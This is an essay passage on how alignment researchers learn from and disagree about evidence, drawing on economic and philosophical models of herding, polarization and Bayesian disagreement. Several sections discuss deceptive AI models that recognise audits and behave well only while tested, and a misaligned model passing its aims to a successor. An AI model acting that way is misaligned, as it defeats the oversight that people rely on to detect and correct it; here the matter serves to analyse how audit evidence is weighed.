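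Human researchers have less reason to report the approaches they rejected, because writing them up takes effort and earns little credit. Michelini and Osorio compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, since no researcher gains by reporting her own rejected approaches even though everyone would gain if all did. They suggest rewarding scientists for contributing to other people's successes.

### If one standard is correct

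The advantage of diversity depends on letting each scientist judge her own success. Michelini and Osorio also scored the same behaviour by treating one randomly chosen member's standard as correct for her whole community, while the other members still followed their own. Diverse groups then never did better than uniform ones, and they did worse as d increased. Diverse groups still did better with total sharing in a complete network than with partial sharing on a ring.

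The right measure of success in alignment research depends on what is at stake. If Hanna's team builds a customer-service assistant and Luis's team studies methods for future systems, each can reasonably judge its own work. It would be odd to call Hanna's assistant a failure because its training might not work on a model that nobody has built. But suppose a company is about to release a very capable system that would harm everybody if it were unsafe. If the safety method failed, people like Hanna might still be satisfied with it, and the community would look fairly successful on a measure that averages satisfaction, even though the only outcome that mattered was bad. Michelini and Osorio warn against applying their result where a single standard is correct.

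Most disagreements over alignment methods probably fall between these cases. Everyone gains if a method makes models less deceptive, but teams also have their own requirements, such as low cost or readable reasoning. Economists have studied choices like these, in which part of the value is shared and part is personal.

### How much difference is best

Immorlica, Mao and Tzamos (2019), in *Diversity and Exploration in Social Learning*, model people who choose one after another, such as students choosing a college. A student can inspect as many colleges as she likes, at a cost for each, and then picks one of those she has seen. Later students learn the quality of every college that an earlier student inspected. The value of college i to student t is

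$$v_{i,t} = q_i + s_{i,t}$$

Here q is the college's quality, which is the same for everyone, and s is how well it suits this student. Both are normally distributed around zero, q with variance 1 − σ² and s with variance σ². Increasing σ makes tastes differ more without changing the overall spread of values, so a society with varied tastes does not start out with better colleges.

At σ = 0, everyone wants the same thing. As soon as one student finds a good enough college, all later students go there and nobody inspects another. The average benefit therefore stays below a fixed limit however many students there are. At σ = 1, a college's value to one student reveals nothing about its value to the next. Every student has to search from scratch, and the average benefit is no higher than with identical tastes. Between these extremes, some student is occasionally unhappy with all the known colleges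 and inspects a new one, and later students can use what she learns. For T students, the average benefit is then

$$\sqrt{1-\sigma^2}\,\sqrt{2\ln(1+\sigma^2\ln T)}$$

give or take a constant. This has no upper limit, but it grows extremely slowly. At σ = 0.5, it rises from about 1.07 for 100 students to only about 1.50 for a million.

The best level of diversity depends on how long the search lasts. Over a very short period, societies with similar tastes do better, because the extra exploration that comes from varied tastes has not yet helped. Over an intermediate period, societies with more varied tastes can overtake them. Over an extremely long period, societies with fairly similar tastes do better again, because even they will have explored enough, and their knowledge of the common quality is more useful to each member. Immorlica and colleagues proved that this last phase must eventually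 come, but never saw it in simulations of up to a million rounds. A society with σ = 0.75 overtook one with σ = 0.25 after about 1,000 rounds, but had not overtaken one with σ = 0.5 after a million.

This agrees with Michelini and Osorio's finding that diverse groups start slowly, although the two models have little else in common. It also suggests that moderate differences are safer than large ones. Immorlica and colleagues describe an exception, in which a few options are "diamonds", so valuable that everyone would want them whatever their tastes. People with completely different tastes then do far better over a wide range of periods, because each keeps inspecting new options until somebody finds a diamond. An alignment method that worked under every criterion would be a diamond. If researchers think such a method exists but is rare, they have more reason to welcome colleagues with unusual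 aims.

### Herds, and what people can see of one another

Students in this model learn the quality of what others inspected, but people often see only what others chose. Economists showed in the early 1990s that seeing only choices can produce a herd, in which everyone ignores their own evidence and copies the people before them.

Suppose each researcher has private evidence about whether method A or method B is better, and that evidence is right 70 per cent of the time. The first two both choose A. The third has evidence for B, but she infers that the first two had evidence for A. Their two pieces of evidence outweigh her one, so she still gives A a 70 per cent chance of being better and chooses it. She would also have chosen A if her own evidence had favoured it, so her choice reveals nothing about her evidence, and everyone after her is in the same position. The probability that the first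 two both have misleading evidence is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, and in that case everyone chooses the worse method.

Differences in preference can prevent this. Suppose the third researcher likes B for reasons of her own and will choose A only if she is at least 80 per cent sure that it is better. If her evidence favours B, she is only 70 per cent sure that A is better, so she chooses B. If her evidence favours A, she is about 93 per cent sure and chooses A. Anyone who knows her preference can work out her evidence from her choice. Goeree, Palfrey and Rogers (2006) proved in *Social learning with private and common values* that if people have varied private preferences, then under weak conditions a long enough sequence of choices always reveals the truth. This may take a long time, and people can stay nearly certain of the wrong answer for a long period before suddenly switching.

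In Goeree and colleagues' model, people see everyone who chose before them. Lobel and Sadler extended the result to networks in which people see only some of the others, and found that it depends on how many links people have. In their example, if a friend who loves Japanese food goes to a Japanese restaurant, you learn little about the restaurant because she would probably have gone there anyway, but if she goes to an Italian one, it is probably very good. Someone who sees only a few people can rarely tell whether their choices reflect taste or quality, so she does better when their tastes are like her own. Someone who sees many people can average out their tastes, and varied tastes then help because some people always act on their own evidence instead of following the crowd.

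Even in a dense network, people need to recognise whose choices they are seeing. In one of Lobel and Sadler's examples, most people belong to two large groups with opposite preferences, and members of each group watch only their own group. Each group may herd on a different option. A small third group has varied preferences and experiments, but nobody can identify its members, so its experiments help no one. If members of the two large groups keep seeing occasional choices from the other, both groups eventually learn the truth.

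Aybas and Jackson (2026), in *Social Learning with Endogenous Information and the Countervailing Effects of Homophily*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They find that homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people, hurts learning when people have few friends and helps when they have many.

In one model, people choose between a safe option, such as a minimum-wage job, and a risky one, such as university. The risky option is good or bad for everyone, but some people bear a high cost if they take it and others bear none. Each person sees what her friends in the previous generation chose, what it cost them and whether it paid off. People with no cost always take the risk and never lose by it, so someone with a high cost learns nothing from their success and needs to see another high-cost person try.

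Suppose the option is in fact good, and that there are two groups, blue and green. High-cost blues take the risk unless they see it fail, but high-cost greens take it only after seeing a high-cost person succeed. In the long run, the share g of high-cost greens who take the risk satisfies

$$g = 1 - \left(1 - \left[h\,\pi_g\,g + (1-h)\,\pi_b\right]\right)^{n}$$

Each green has n friends, and each friend is green with probability h. The shares of greens and blues with a high cost are π_g and π_b. The square bracket is the probability that a given friend is a high-cost person who took the risk, and the whole expression is the probability of having at least one such friend. Solving the equation with Aybas and Jackson's illustrative values, π_g = 0.6 and π_b = 0.3, gives these shares of high-cost greens who take the risk.

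| Number of friends | Half of friends are green | 90% of friends are green |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 7% |
| 2 | 52% | 54% |
| 5 | 94% | 98% |

When each person has one friend, greens who mix mainly with greens seldom see anyone try, so few of them do. When each has five, most high-cost greens have already taken the risk of trying. A green friend is then more useful than a non-green one, because she is more likely to have a high cost herself.

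The two models differ in what people observe and in where the information comes from.

| | Lobel and Sadler | Aybas and Jackson |
|---|---|---|
| What people see | Others' choices | Others' choices and costs, and whether the risk paid off |
| Source of information | Private evidence that everyone already has | Only the experience of people who take the risk |
| With few links | Similar neighbours help, because their choices are easier to interpret | Similar neighbours hurt, because a whole group may never try |
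| With many links | Varied neighbours help, because some still act on their own evidence | Similar neighbours help, because their results apply to the observer |

Aybas and Jackson attribute the disagreement mainly to the source of information. In their model, a group can remain ignorant because none of its members takes the risk, much as Zollman's researchers lose a good treatment when everyone stops working on it.

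Alignment research resembles Aybas and Jackson's model more closely, since teams usually publish results and those results exist only if somebody ran the project. If a company adopts a method without publishing its tests, though, outsiders see only a choice and face the problem of the friend in the Japanese restaurant. They can't tell whether the company found that the method works well or just needed something cheap. In either model, people learn more when they know what the person they are watching wanted.

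### Free exploration and misleading averages

A community could collect everyone's results and publish an average for each method. *Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems* (Schmit and Riquelme, 2018) studies an online platform that does this for people with different tastes. Each user sees a score for every item, adds her own preference and chooses the item with the highest total. She then rates that item, and the platform updates its score.

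If the ratings measure quality accurately, the platform doesn't need to encourage exploration, because someone with unusual taste will choose a neglected item anyway. The total loss from users choosing the wrong item grows only logarithmically with the number of users, so the average loss per user approaches zero. This requires every item to have some users who like it enough to outweigh any difference in quality. Otherwise, an item with a bad early score may still disappear.

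Ordinary ratings, however, mix an item's quality with the tastes of those who chose it. Suppose a platform lists two hotels, with qualities of 0.7 and 0.5. Half of all travellers have a personal reason to like the better hotel, such as its location, which adds 1 to their rating of it. Independently, half have such a reason to like the worse hotel. While the platform ranks the better hotel first, travellers choose the worse one only if they have a reason to like it and none to like the other. All its guests therefore add the extra point, and its average rating is 1.5. The better hotel gets everybody else, including travellers with no preference who follow the ranking. Only two thirds of its guests add the extra point, so its average is about 1.37 and the ranking reverses.

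The worse hotel then attracts the indifferent travellers, and its rating starts to fall in turn. Schmit and Riquelme proved that, if the difference in quality is not too large, a platform that relies on such averages keeps misleading a constant share of its users, however much data it collects. The proof covers simple yes-or-no preferences like those in the example, but simulations with three other patterns of preference gave the same result. In a more elaborate simulation with 2,000 users and 500 items, a system that learned from the choices of users who had received perfect recommendations did barely better than no recommendations. The best system learned from users who had received items at random.

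Published success rates for alignment methods probably have the same bias. Teams with no particular requirements tend to use the standard method. A specialised method attracts the teams it suits, so its average success rate looks higher than it would if every team used it. Random assignment would remove the bias, but few teams would let somebody else choose their method. Schmit and Riquelme also suggest asking users how an item compared with what they expected, which would separate the item's quality from the users' taste. They did not test whether people can answer this accurately.

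### Reports that leave out the criterion

Unlike the hotel guests, who rate their stays on the same scale, alignment teams may be counting different things. In the earlier invented example of methods A and B, suppose Hanna's camp judges methods by the benchmark and Luis's camp relies on the interpretability check. Hanna accurately reports a success rate of 0.70 for A, and Luis accurately reports 0.60 for B.

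If neither report mentions the criterion, Luis sees that method A succeeds 70 per cent of the time and his current method 60 per cent, so he switches to A. Only 40 per cent of models trained with A pass the interpretability check, so his success rate by his own standard falls from 60 to 40 per cent. He followed a rule that works well in the bandit models, where everyone's successes count equally, but he would have done better without Hanna's report.

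He may also take a long time to find his mistake. Suppose each camp's figure comes from 100 projects and Luis starts from a = b = 1, so that he expects success rates of about 0.70 for A and 0.60 for B. He now runs his own projects with A, and 40 per cent of them pass his check. If nobody else reports on A, he needs about 50 projects before its pooled record falls below B's. If Hanna's camp publishes three more projects for every one of his, the pooled rate for A settles at

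$$\frac{3 \times 0.70 + 0.40}{4} = 0.625$$

This is still above 0.60, so he never goes back. If the rest of his camp reasons as he does, nobody works on B, even though B is better by the camp's own standard. A real researcher would probably notice that his results were worse than the published ones, but he might blame his own technique.

Aybas and Jackson similarly conclude from their model that publishing success rates separately for people with different costs can be much more informative than publishing an overall rate. The equivalent in alignment would be each team publishing its results separately for each criterion.

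Naming the criterion would stop Luis from switching, because he would see that 0.70 was a benchmark score, but he still would not know how A does on the interpretability check. Scientists in Michelini and Osorio's model never have this problem, because they know what an approach is worth to them as soon as they hear of it. Luis can find out only if someone runs his check on models trained with A, and Hanna's camp has no reason of its own to run it. He could run it himself if her camp released the trained models along with the scores.

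## When researchers want the same thing but read the evidence differently

Petra, Jonas and Sofia, three imaginary alignment researchers, all want a training method that stops an AI model from deceiving its users. Each thinks a new method is as likely to have worked as to have failed. A team they trust then audits the trained model and finds no deception. All three believe the report, and all three think the audit would find no deception 95 per cent of the time if the method had worked. They disagree only about how often it would find none if the method had failed.

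Petra says 10 per cent, because she thinks a deceptive model would nearly always give itself away. Jonas says 90 per cent, because he thinks most deceptive models would recognise the audit and behave well. Sofia says 98 per cent. She thinks a model with something to hide would be careful throughout, whereas an honest one would occasionally say something misleading by mistake. If q is the probability of a clean audit when the method has failed, Bayes' rule gives

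$$P(\text{worked} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times q} = \frac{0.95}{0.95 + q}$$

The table shows how confident each of them would be that the method worked. The last column assumes that every audit is an independent test.

| | q | After one clean audit | After one audit that finds deception | After 50 clean audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petra | 0.10 | 0.905 | 0.053 | over 0.999 |
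| Jonas | 0.90 | 0.514 | 0.333 | 0.937 |
| Sofia | 0.98 | 0.492 | 0.714 | 0.174 |

Jonas and Sofia differ by about 2 percentage points after one clean audit and by 76 points after 50 clean audits, even though they have seen the same results and calculated correctly. Anyone who wants to change Sofia's mind has to argue about q, and the audits provide no evidence about q unless someone knows which of the audited models were deceptive.

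### Starting beliefs and likelihoods

Researchers can also disagree because they began with different prior beliefs, or priors, and this kind of disagreement is much easier to resolve. Suppose two people share Petra's view of the audit, but one begins 90 per cent confident in the method and the other 20 per cent. After one clean audit, they are 99 and 70 per cent confident. After three, both are above 99 per cent. Their priors matter less with each clean audit because each one multiplies both people's odds by the same 9.5.

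That multiplier is the diagnosticity of the result, and anyone can calculate it from a person's belief before and after seeing the audit. Someone who goes from 0.20 to 0.70 has moved from odds of 0.25 to 2.33, so she must think a clean audit is about nine times as likely if the method worked as if it didn't. Someone who goes from 0.69 to 0.70 must think a clean audit is very weak evidence. The two now agree about the method and might think they are allies, but another clean audit would move the first to 0.96 and the second to 0.71.

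Researchers seldom publish both numbers. They usually say only how confident they are now, which doesn't show whether a sceptic had low expectations from the start or thinks the test is weak. A sceptic who had low expectations needs more results of the same kind, while one who thinks the test is weak, like Marek in the earlier example, needs evidence about the test itself.

### When one cause could make every audit clean

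Petra's confidence after 50 audits depends on the assumption that they are independent. A deceptive model that can recognise one audit can probably recognise others like it. Suppose Petra accepts that if the method failed, there is a 20 per cent chance that it produced a model able to pass every audit of this type. Otherwise, the model would pass each one 10 per cent of the time, as she thought before. Her odds after n clean audits are then

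$$\frac{0.95^{\,n}}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1^{\,n}}$$

| Clean audits in a row | Petra's belief if audits are independent | Her belief if one cause could make them all clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.905 | 0.772 |
| 2 | 0.989 | 0.813 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.810 |
| 10 | over 0.999 | 0.750 |

The first two audits rule out most of the clumsy deceivers. After that, further clean audits give her no evidence against a model that recognises every audit. Her confidence even starts to fall, because such a model never slips up, whereas a sound model has a 40 per cent chance of slipping up at least once in ten audits. If sound models never slipped up, her confidence would keep rising but could not exceed 1/1.2, or about 0.83. To go higher, she would need an audit that a model could not pass by recognising the earlier ones.

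Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) give a similar example in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*. Inspectors who find nuclear residue at one site in a country have strong evidence of a secret weapons programme, and residue at three sites would probably convince them. But if they find it everywhere they look, they should begin to suspect their instruments, because the evidence was only convincing on the assumption that the instruments worked.

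### Disagreement after unlimited evidence

The statistician Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that a person who updates by Bayes' rule will eventually learn the truth, provided that she did not rule it out at the start and the evidence bears on it. Two such people who see the same evidence should therefore end up agreeing. But the argument assumes that they know how likely each result is under each hypothesis. Acemoglu and colleagues asked what happens if they are very slightly unsure of these probabilities.

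Suppose Vera and Otto run an unlimited number of tests on a method, and each test points to either success or failure. Before the tests, Vera thinks the probability that the method worked is one third, and Otto thinks it is two thirds. Vera is 99 per cent sure that between 75.5 and 76.5 per cent of the test results are correct, while Otto is 99 per cent sure that the figure is between 73.5 and 74.5 per cent. Each gives the remaining 1 per cent to the possibility that the tests behave in some other way, in which case all shares of results pointing to success are equally likely, whether or not the method worked.

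In the long run, 76 per cent of the tests point to success. Vera expected this share if the method worked and thinks it about 9,900 times less likely if it failed, so she ends up almost certain that it worked. Otto did not expect 76 per cent under either hypothesis. He concludes that the tests do not work as he thought and that he can learn nothing from them, so he goes back to two thirds. If the share had been 74 per cent, Otto would have become certain and Vera would have stayed at one third. For any other share, at least one of them fails to learn, and their beliefs are always at least a third apart.

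The gap would remain even if the 1 per cent were reduced to a millionth and the two ranges almost touched. Each researcher is nearly certain beforehand that they will learn the truth, and equally certain that the other will not. Both now expect 76 per cent of future tests to point to success, so a good record of predicting audit results does not show that someone has interpreted those results correctly.

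Otto's reaction is hard to take seriously, because most people who expected 74 per cent would regard 76 per cent as close enough. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that some tiny uncertainty can break any agreement of Savage's kind, but not that every tiny uncertainty does. In a large class of smoother cases, whether agreement survives depends on how people treat large surprises.

Suppose Vera and Otto both start out thinking a method is equally likely to have worked or failed. Vera expects 80 per cent of tests to point the right way, and Otto expects 70 per cent. In the long run, 80 per cent of tests point to success. If the method worked, Otto's estimate was off by 10 percentage points. If it failed, he expected only 30 per cent of tests to point to success, so he was off by 50. He has to decide how much less likely the larger error is. If he thinks errors follow a normal distribution, which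 has thin tails, then the smaller he expects errors to be, the less likely he finds a 50-point error relative to a 10-point one. As the size of the errors he expects approaches zero, he becomes as sure as Vera that the method worked.

With fat tails, such as those of the Pareto distribution, an error five times as large is always less likely by the same factor, however small Otto expects errors to be. If that factor is 25, he ends up at 25/26, or 0.96, while Vera is certain. That is a small disagreement, but if they had expected 90 and 60 per cent, Otto would have stopped at about 0.74. It is natural to assume fat tails when you are unsure how large your own errors tend to be, as anyone estimating how often deceptive models pass audits seems likely to be.

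For agreement to fail, people must also think that the evidence might point the wrong way. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz showed in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (2006), an earlier version of the paper, that two people come to agree if both are sure that more than half of the tests point the right way, even if they have no idea how many more. Both then accept whichever answer most of the results favor in the long run. Without that certainty, seeing the same results can increase their disagreement, and for every model of this type, some starting beliefs guarantee that it will. Petra and Sofia don't meet the condition, because they disagree about which way a clean audit points.

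The failure may also take a long time to appear. If two people's uncertainty is small enough, their beliefs first converge and can stay close for any length of time before they separate. But the uncertainty may have to be very small. In one of Acemoglu and colleagues' examples, two people with starting beliefs of one third and two thirds know the relevant probabilities to about three decimal places, which is more precise than anything alignment researchers know about their audits. Even so, their expected disagreement shrinks only at first. It begins to grow rapidly after about 30 observations and eventually approaches five ninths, which is more than they started with.

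### A community that shares its data but not its interpretation

Vera and Otto never discuss why they read the tests differently. Researchers do talk about such things, and a 2023 simulation examines whether this helps. As in Zollman's models, agents see batches of results and update by Bayes' rule, but here everyone in the community sees every result, and the agents disagree about what the results mean.

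The agents want to know whether a hypothesis is true, which in the simulation it always is. Every data point is a 1 or a 0. If the hypothesis is true, half of the data points are 1s, and if it is false, more of them are, typically 60 per cent. All the agents know the share of 1s to expect if the hypothesis is false, but each has her own estimate, x, of the share to expect if it is true. The simulation draws each agent's x at random from a range centred on the correct value of 0.5. Every agent starts with a belief of 0.5 in the hypothesis, so none of their disagreement comes from different priors.

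An agent whose x is far enough from 0.5 will read good evidence as bad. When half of the data are 1s, each pair of data points multiplies her odds by

$$\frac{x(1-x)}{0.6 \times 0.4}$$

This is greater than 1 only if x lies between 0.4 and 0.6. An agent with x = 0.3 or x = 0.7 becomes more confident that the hypothesis is false with every batch of typical data, and larger batches make her even more confident.

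In each round, the community receives a new batch of evidence and everyone updates on it. Each agent then replaces her x with the average x of all agents, including herself, whose x and belief about the hypothesis are both similar to hers. The simulation sets separate limits on how much each can differ. Any agent whose x has changed then reconsiders all the evidence so far. A run ends when every agent has either accepted the hypothesis (probability above 0.99) or rejected it (probability below 0.01), or after 5,000 rounds.

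Averaged over all settings, 78 per cent of runs ended in a correct consensus. Fewer than 5 per cent ended in a wrong consensus at nearly every setting, so communities that failed mostly did so by polarizing, which here means any outcome short of full agreement. The range from which the agents drew their opinions of x mattered more than any other setting. When every agent's x began within 0.2 of the correct value, the community almost always reached the right answer.

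Larger batches of data sometimes made polarization more likely. To see how, suppose three agents have values of x of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and any two of them talk only if their values of x and their beliefs each differ by no more than 0.3.

| | Belief after 10 data points, 5 of them 1s | Belief after 100 data points, 50 of them 1s |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.001 |
| x = 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.885 |
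| x = 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.001 |

After the small batch, the middle agent's belief is still within 0.3 of the others', so she talks to both. They each average her x with their own, which moves them to 0.4 and 0.6. If the next batch is similar, all three will be close enough to talk, and they will settle on 0.5, the correct value. After the large batch, the middle agent's belief is too far from the others' for her to talk to either of them. The other two agree that the hypothesis is almost certainly false, but for opposite reasons. Their values of x are 0.4 apart, so they don't talk to each other either. Nobody's x changes, and the next batch makes everyone more certain.

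In the range tested, larger batches did pronounced harm mainly when the limit on how far apart two agents' values of x could be for them to talk was between 0.2 and 0.4, and when initial opinions of x were fairly widely spread. With a lower limit, agents spoke only to those who already read the data as they did, so batch size made little difference. With a higher limit, the two mistaken agents in the example could talk to each other even after the large batch, and their errors would cancel out. The harm also depended on the limit on differences in belief, because if that limit was very high, agents talked whatever the data did to their beliefs. The largest drop in correct consensus came between batches of 5 and 25 data points.

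In Zollman's models, by contrast, larger samples only help, because everyone reads them correctly. The 2023 simulation paper does not recommend smaller studies, which have other drawbacks. Even in its simulation, small batches made communities slower. They also made communities more likely to agree on the wrong answer when well-informed agents came into contact with, and were drawn towards, agents who erred in only one direction. The paper suggests instead that scientists discuss how to interpret evidence, for example at conferences devoted to the question, and become less confident when their peers disagree.

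Discussion works so well in the simulation partly because the average opinion of x starts close to the truth, so agents who talk to enough people end up near the right value. The modellers call this a "wisdom of the crowd" assumption and would like to see what happens without it. The assumption is doubtful for alignment. Nobody knows how often a deceptive model passes a typical audit, and researchers who have read the same papers and used the same tools could easily all be wrong in the same direction, in which case averaging their opinions would not correct the error.

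### Distrust of people who disagree

The agents in that simulation never doubt a result because of who produced it, but those in O'Connor and Weatherall's *Scientific Polarization* (2017) do. The paper's example is the dispute over chronic Lyme disease. Some doctors believe that the infection can survive a short course of antibiotics and that patients need long-term treatment. They cite studies in which macaques still tested positive after intensive treatment. Most doctors attribute the lasting symptoms to earlier damage or other illnesses, and cite randomised trials in which long-term antibiotics brought no benefit. Both sides want patients to get better and can read the same studies. But the majority regard the minority as quacks, and the minority suspect their critics of serving the insurance industry.

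O'Connor and Weatherall adapted Zollman's 2007 model so that agents give less weight to results from people whose beliefs differ from their own. Let d be the difference between two agents' beliefs that the new method is better, and let m measure how quickly trust falls as that difference grows. The agents use Jeffrey's rule, a version of Bayes' rule for evidence that may not be genuine. In the main version of the model, the rule works out as

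$$\text{new belief} = \text{old belief} + (1 - m\,d)\,(\text{belief with full trust} - \text{old belief})$$

and once m × d reaches 1, the agent ignores the evidence completely. In another version, she then treats it as a reason to believe the opposite.

Suppose m is 2, one agent is at 0.6 and another at 0.3. The first tries the new method and gets a good result. He trusts his own data fully, but the second agent moves only 40 per cent as far as she would if she trusted him completely, so the gap between them widens. If he rises to 0.88 and she rises to 0.45, they are 0.43 apart, and his next result will move her only 14 per cent as far as it would with complete trust. Before long she may stop listening to him altogether, even though all his results were genuine and at first persuaded her a little.

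Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, 40 per cent of runs ended with everyone accepting the better method, 10 per cent with everyone rejecting it, and 50 per cent in stable polarization. They warn against taking the exact figures seriously, since these depend on the choice of settings, and a single permanent dissenter is enough for a run to count as polarized. Without distrust, every run would have ended in consensus. When m was 1, so that agents always gave one another at least a little weight, stable polarization never occurred, but consensus took two to three times as long. As distrust increased further, polarization became more common and more of the community ended up preferring the worse method.

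An agent in this model knows how to interpret a result from the new method, and her own trials would eventually convince her. She doesn't run them because she prefers the old method, and using it teaches her nothing about the new one. Sofia, by contrast, would draw the same conclusion from 50 clean audits even if she had carried them out herself. One can therefore tell distrust from a difference in interpretation by asking a sceptic whether she would change her mind if her own laboratory got the same result.

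Alignment research gives people reason for distrust, because companies often audit the models they sell. Scientists also have to judge one another's reliability, and O'Connor and Weatherall think it defensible, though not necessarily rational, to do this by whether a colleague's conclusions seem right. But a researcher who does so uses her current belief to decide whether to listen to the evidence against it. A colleague's methods or financial interests would be a safer guide, since they don't depend on whether she agrees with him.

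### Results without the decisions behind them

People who trust each other and interpret results the same way can still fail to learn if they see only part of what happened. *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes* (Danenberg and Wolitzky, 2026) studies agents who see others' outcomes but not their actions. In one example, a parent knows how many local children have caught a disease but not how many had been vaccinated. A low number might mean that the disease is mild, or that it is highly infectious and most parents took precautions.

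Suppose the disease infects 60 per cent of unvaccinated children and 10 per cent of vaccinated ones if it is highly infectious, but 30 and 2 per cent if it is not. Parents have some private information about how infectious it is, so more of them vaccinate if it is highly infectious. If 80 per cent vaccinate when it is highly infectious and about 36 per cent when it is not, then 20 per cent of children fall ill either way, and the next parent cannot tell from the number of sick children how infectious the disease is.

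Danenberg and Wolitzky found that better private information can make this problem worse. People with little information of their own mostly act on what everyone knows, so others can guess what they did and learn from the result. Accurate private information makes their decisions harder to predict, so the results become ambiguous. If the information is very accurate, though, people hardly need to learn from others.

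AI companies know far more about their models than outsiders do. If users rarely see a company's model misbehave, its alignment method may have worked, or it may have failed and the company may have added filters or trained away the visible faults. An outsider who can't tell which happened is right to give q a high value. Unlike the disagreements between Petra, Jonas and Sofia, this problem would shrink if the company published what it had done.

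### What the good behaviour of current models shows

In late 2025, an alignment researcher at Anthropic published an essay arguing that alignment could still turn out to be very hard. Another researcher replied that it was proving much easier than expected. Both thought current models were mostly well aligned and discussed this as evidence, but they disagreed about how likely such good behaviour would be if alignment were hard.

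According to the essay, a pessimist should have expected today's models to behave well, because the predicted difficulties have hardly begun. People can still read what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable, which may become impossible with models much more capable than humans. When models have misbehaved, they have done so in obvious ways, often writing down their bad intentions. And companies have not yet done much training on long-running tasks in the real world, such as making a business profitable, which could reward a model for acquiring resources and influence.

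According to the critic, earlier pessimistic theories predicted that artificial intelligence would behave like a ruthless optimiser, but actual models resemble the people whose writing they learned from. The critic thought this failed prediction should count against the theories. The critic also argued that companies can learn from failures as engineers learn from a collapsed bridge, and that each well-aligned model can help people supervise a slightly more capable successor.

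Suppose, with invented figures, that the critic and the essay's author both expect such good behaviour with 90 per cent probability if alignment is easy. If alignment is hard, the critic expects it with 30 per cent probability and the author with 80 per cent. If both started at even odds, the critic would now be 75 per cent confident that alignment is easy and the author 53 per cent. Another year of similarly good behaviour would probably widen the gap, as extra audits did between Jonas and Sofia. These observations would not be independent either, because a single cause, such as people's continued ability to check what models do, could explain them all.

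The essay's author did think the same evidence helped answer a narrower question. One old worry was that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, might by itself produce a coherent system with bad aims. The author had put the probability of this at 5 to 10 per cent, but lowered it to between 1 and 5 per cent after seeing that it had not happened even as models grew much larger. Between the midpoints of those ranges, the odds fell by a factor of about 2.6. The author therefore counted good behaviour as evidence, but as much stronger evidence about dangers that should have appeared by now than about those that should appear later.

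Part of the dispute was about what the two already expected of future models, before they looked at how current ones behave. The critic thought that each new model would be only slightly more capable than the one before, so the older model could always help to supervise the newer one. The author expected the gaps to grow. A third participant objected that whether they grow depends on the units, since the same progress can look exponential on one scale and linear on another. The author also feared that a misaligned model might help to design its successor and pass on its aims. Observing that today's models behave politely does little to settle either question. Yet the author gave each of the dangers in the essay less than an even chance of leading to catastrophe, so the two may have differed less in their overall forecasts than in what they thought the evidence showed.

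A similar discussion in 2026 included people closer to Sofia's position. One participant thought the methods for observing models were imperfect but good enough to limit the gap between apparent and real alignment. A sceptic replied that nobody could reliably tell, since everyday use can miss hidden misalignment just as a test can. Another pointed out that companies keep training against any misbehaviour they can see, so their models will come to look aligned whether or not they are. This puts q close to 1 for the whole industry, for the same reason that outcomes are ambiguous in Danenberg and Wolitzky's model.

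Some participants also used "aligned" to mean different things. One meant that a model follows the intent of its instructions. Another meant that it would still be good to people after a long period of improving itself, and thought current models would probably fail that standard. Good behaviour today is strong evidence about alignment in the first sense and weak evidence about it in the second, so these two participants could agree on every likelihood and still sound as if they were arguing about the evidence.

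Observed misbehaviour may not settle the argument either. The critic's case already allows for failures that companies notice and correct. If testers find more deception in a new model than in its predecessor, a pessimist can cite the deception and an optimist can cite the tests that caught it. Results would be more informative if the two sides expected different things. The critic's view implies that each generation of models should take less human effort to align than the last, with no drift in values between them. The essay implies that problems should increase once companies train models heavily on long-running tasks with real-world goals. If models trained this way kept behaving well while people could still check their work, the essay's author would have a reason, which today's good behaviour does not provide, to move towards the critic's view.

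## Whether alternatives still need protecting

Zollman's medical researchers can lose a good treatment because they all judge it by the same standard and can all give up on it at once. Hanna's and Luis's camps are less likely to lose a good method this way. As long as Hanna's camp judges methods by the benchmark and Luis's by the interpretability check, one camp will keep using method A and the other method B. Both methods can survive without anyone being stubborn or badly informed. If alignment researchers are divided in this way, perhaps nobody needs to protect the less popular methods.

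### Disagreement as a way of spreading risk

Thomas Kuhn made the best-known argument of this kind in a 1970 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, where he wrote that "individual variability in the application of shared values may serve functions essential to science". He returned to the subject in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977). In *Kuhn's Risk-Spreading Argument and the Organization of Scientific Communities*, D'Agostino (2005) considers the argument one of Kuhn's most profound and regrets that philosophers have neglected it.

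Backing a new theory is risky because most fail, but scientists cannot find out whether one is any good until some of them have worked on it. Kuhn thought that scientists who apply their shared values differently will divide between the new theory and the old one, which spreads the community's risk. If they all followed a single rule for choosing theories, they would all make the same choice at the same time.

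One of Kuhn's examples is the astronomy of Copernicus, which put the sun at the centre instead of the earth. It was no more accurate than Ptolemy's system until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. It also conflicted with the physics of the time, which relied on a stationary earth to explain how stones fall and how pumps work. Calculating a planet's position took as much work as before, but the new system was simpler in another way, because it needed only one circle per planet instead of two to explain the general pattern of the planets' movements. Kepler and Galileo cared about this kind of simplicity. Kuhn argues that if nobody had found a reason other than accuracy to work on the new system, nobody would have made it more accurate, and Copernicus's work might have been forgotten.

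Method B could be in a similar position. Researchers would have no reason to develop it if the field looked only at benchmarks, but Luis's camp has one because B does better on the interpretability check.

Kuhn's further claim, that a community needs a way of choosing theories that lets rational people disagree, is too strong. Mayo-Wilson, in *Discussion Questions*, contrasts Kuhn with the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who held that a community can benefit if a few scientists work on a theory that everybody considers inferior. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, explain that Kitcher thought competition for credit could lead some scientists to do so. Suppose ten teams all believe that one method has a 60 per cent chance of solving a problem and another has a 20 per cent chance, and that the teams using a successful method share the credit equally.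 If nine teams use the better method, each can expect 0.6/9, or about 0.07, of the credit, while the tenth can expect 0.2. A second team would gain by switching, since it could then expect 0.1. Once eight teams use the better method and two use the other, no team gains by moving, so the community divides its effort even though all the teams agree on each method's chances.

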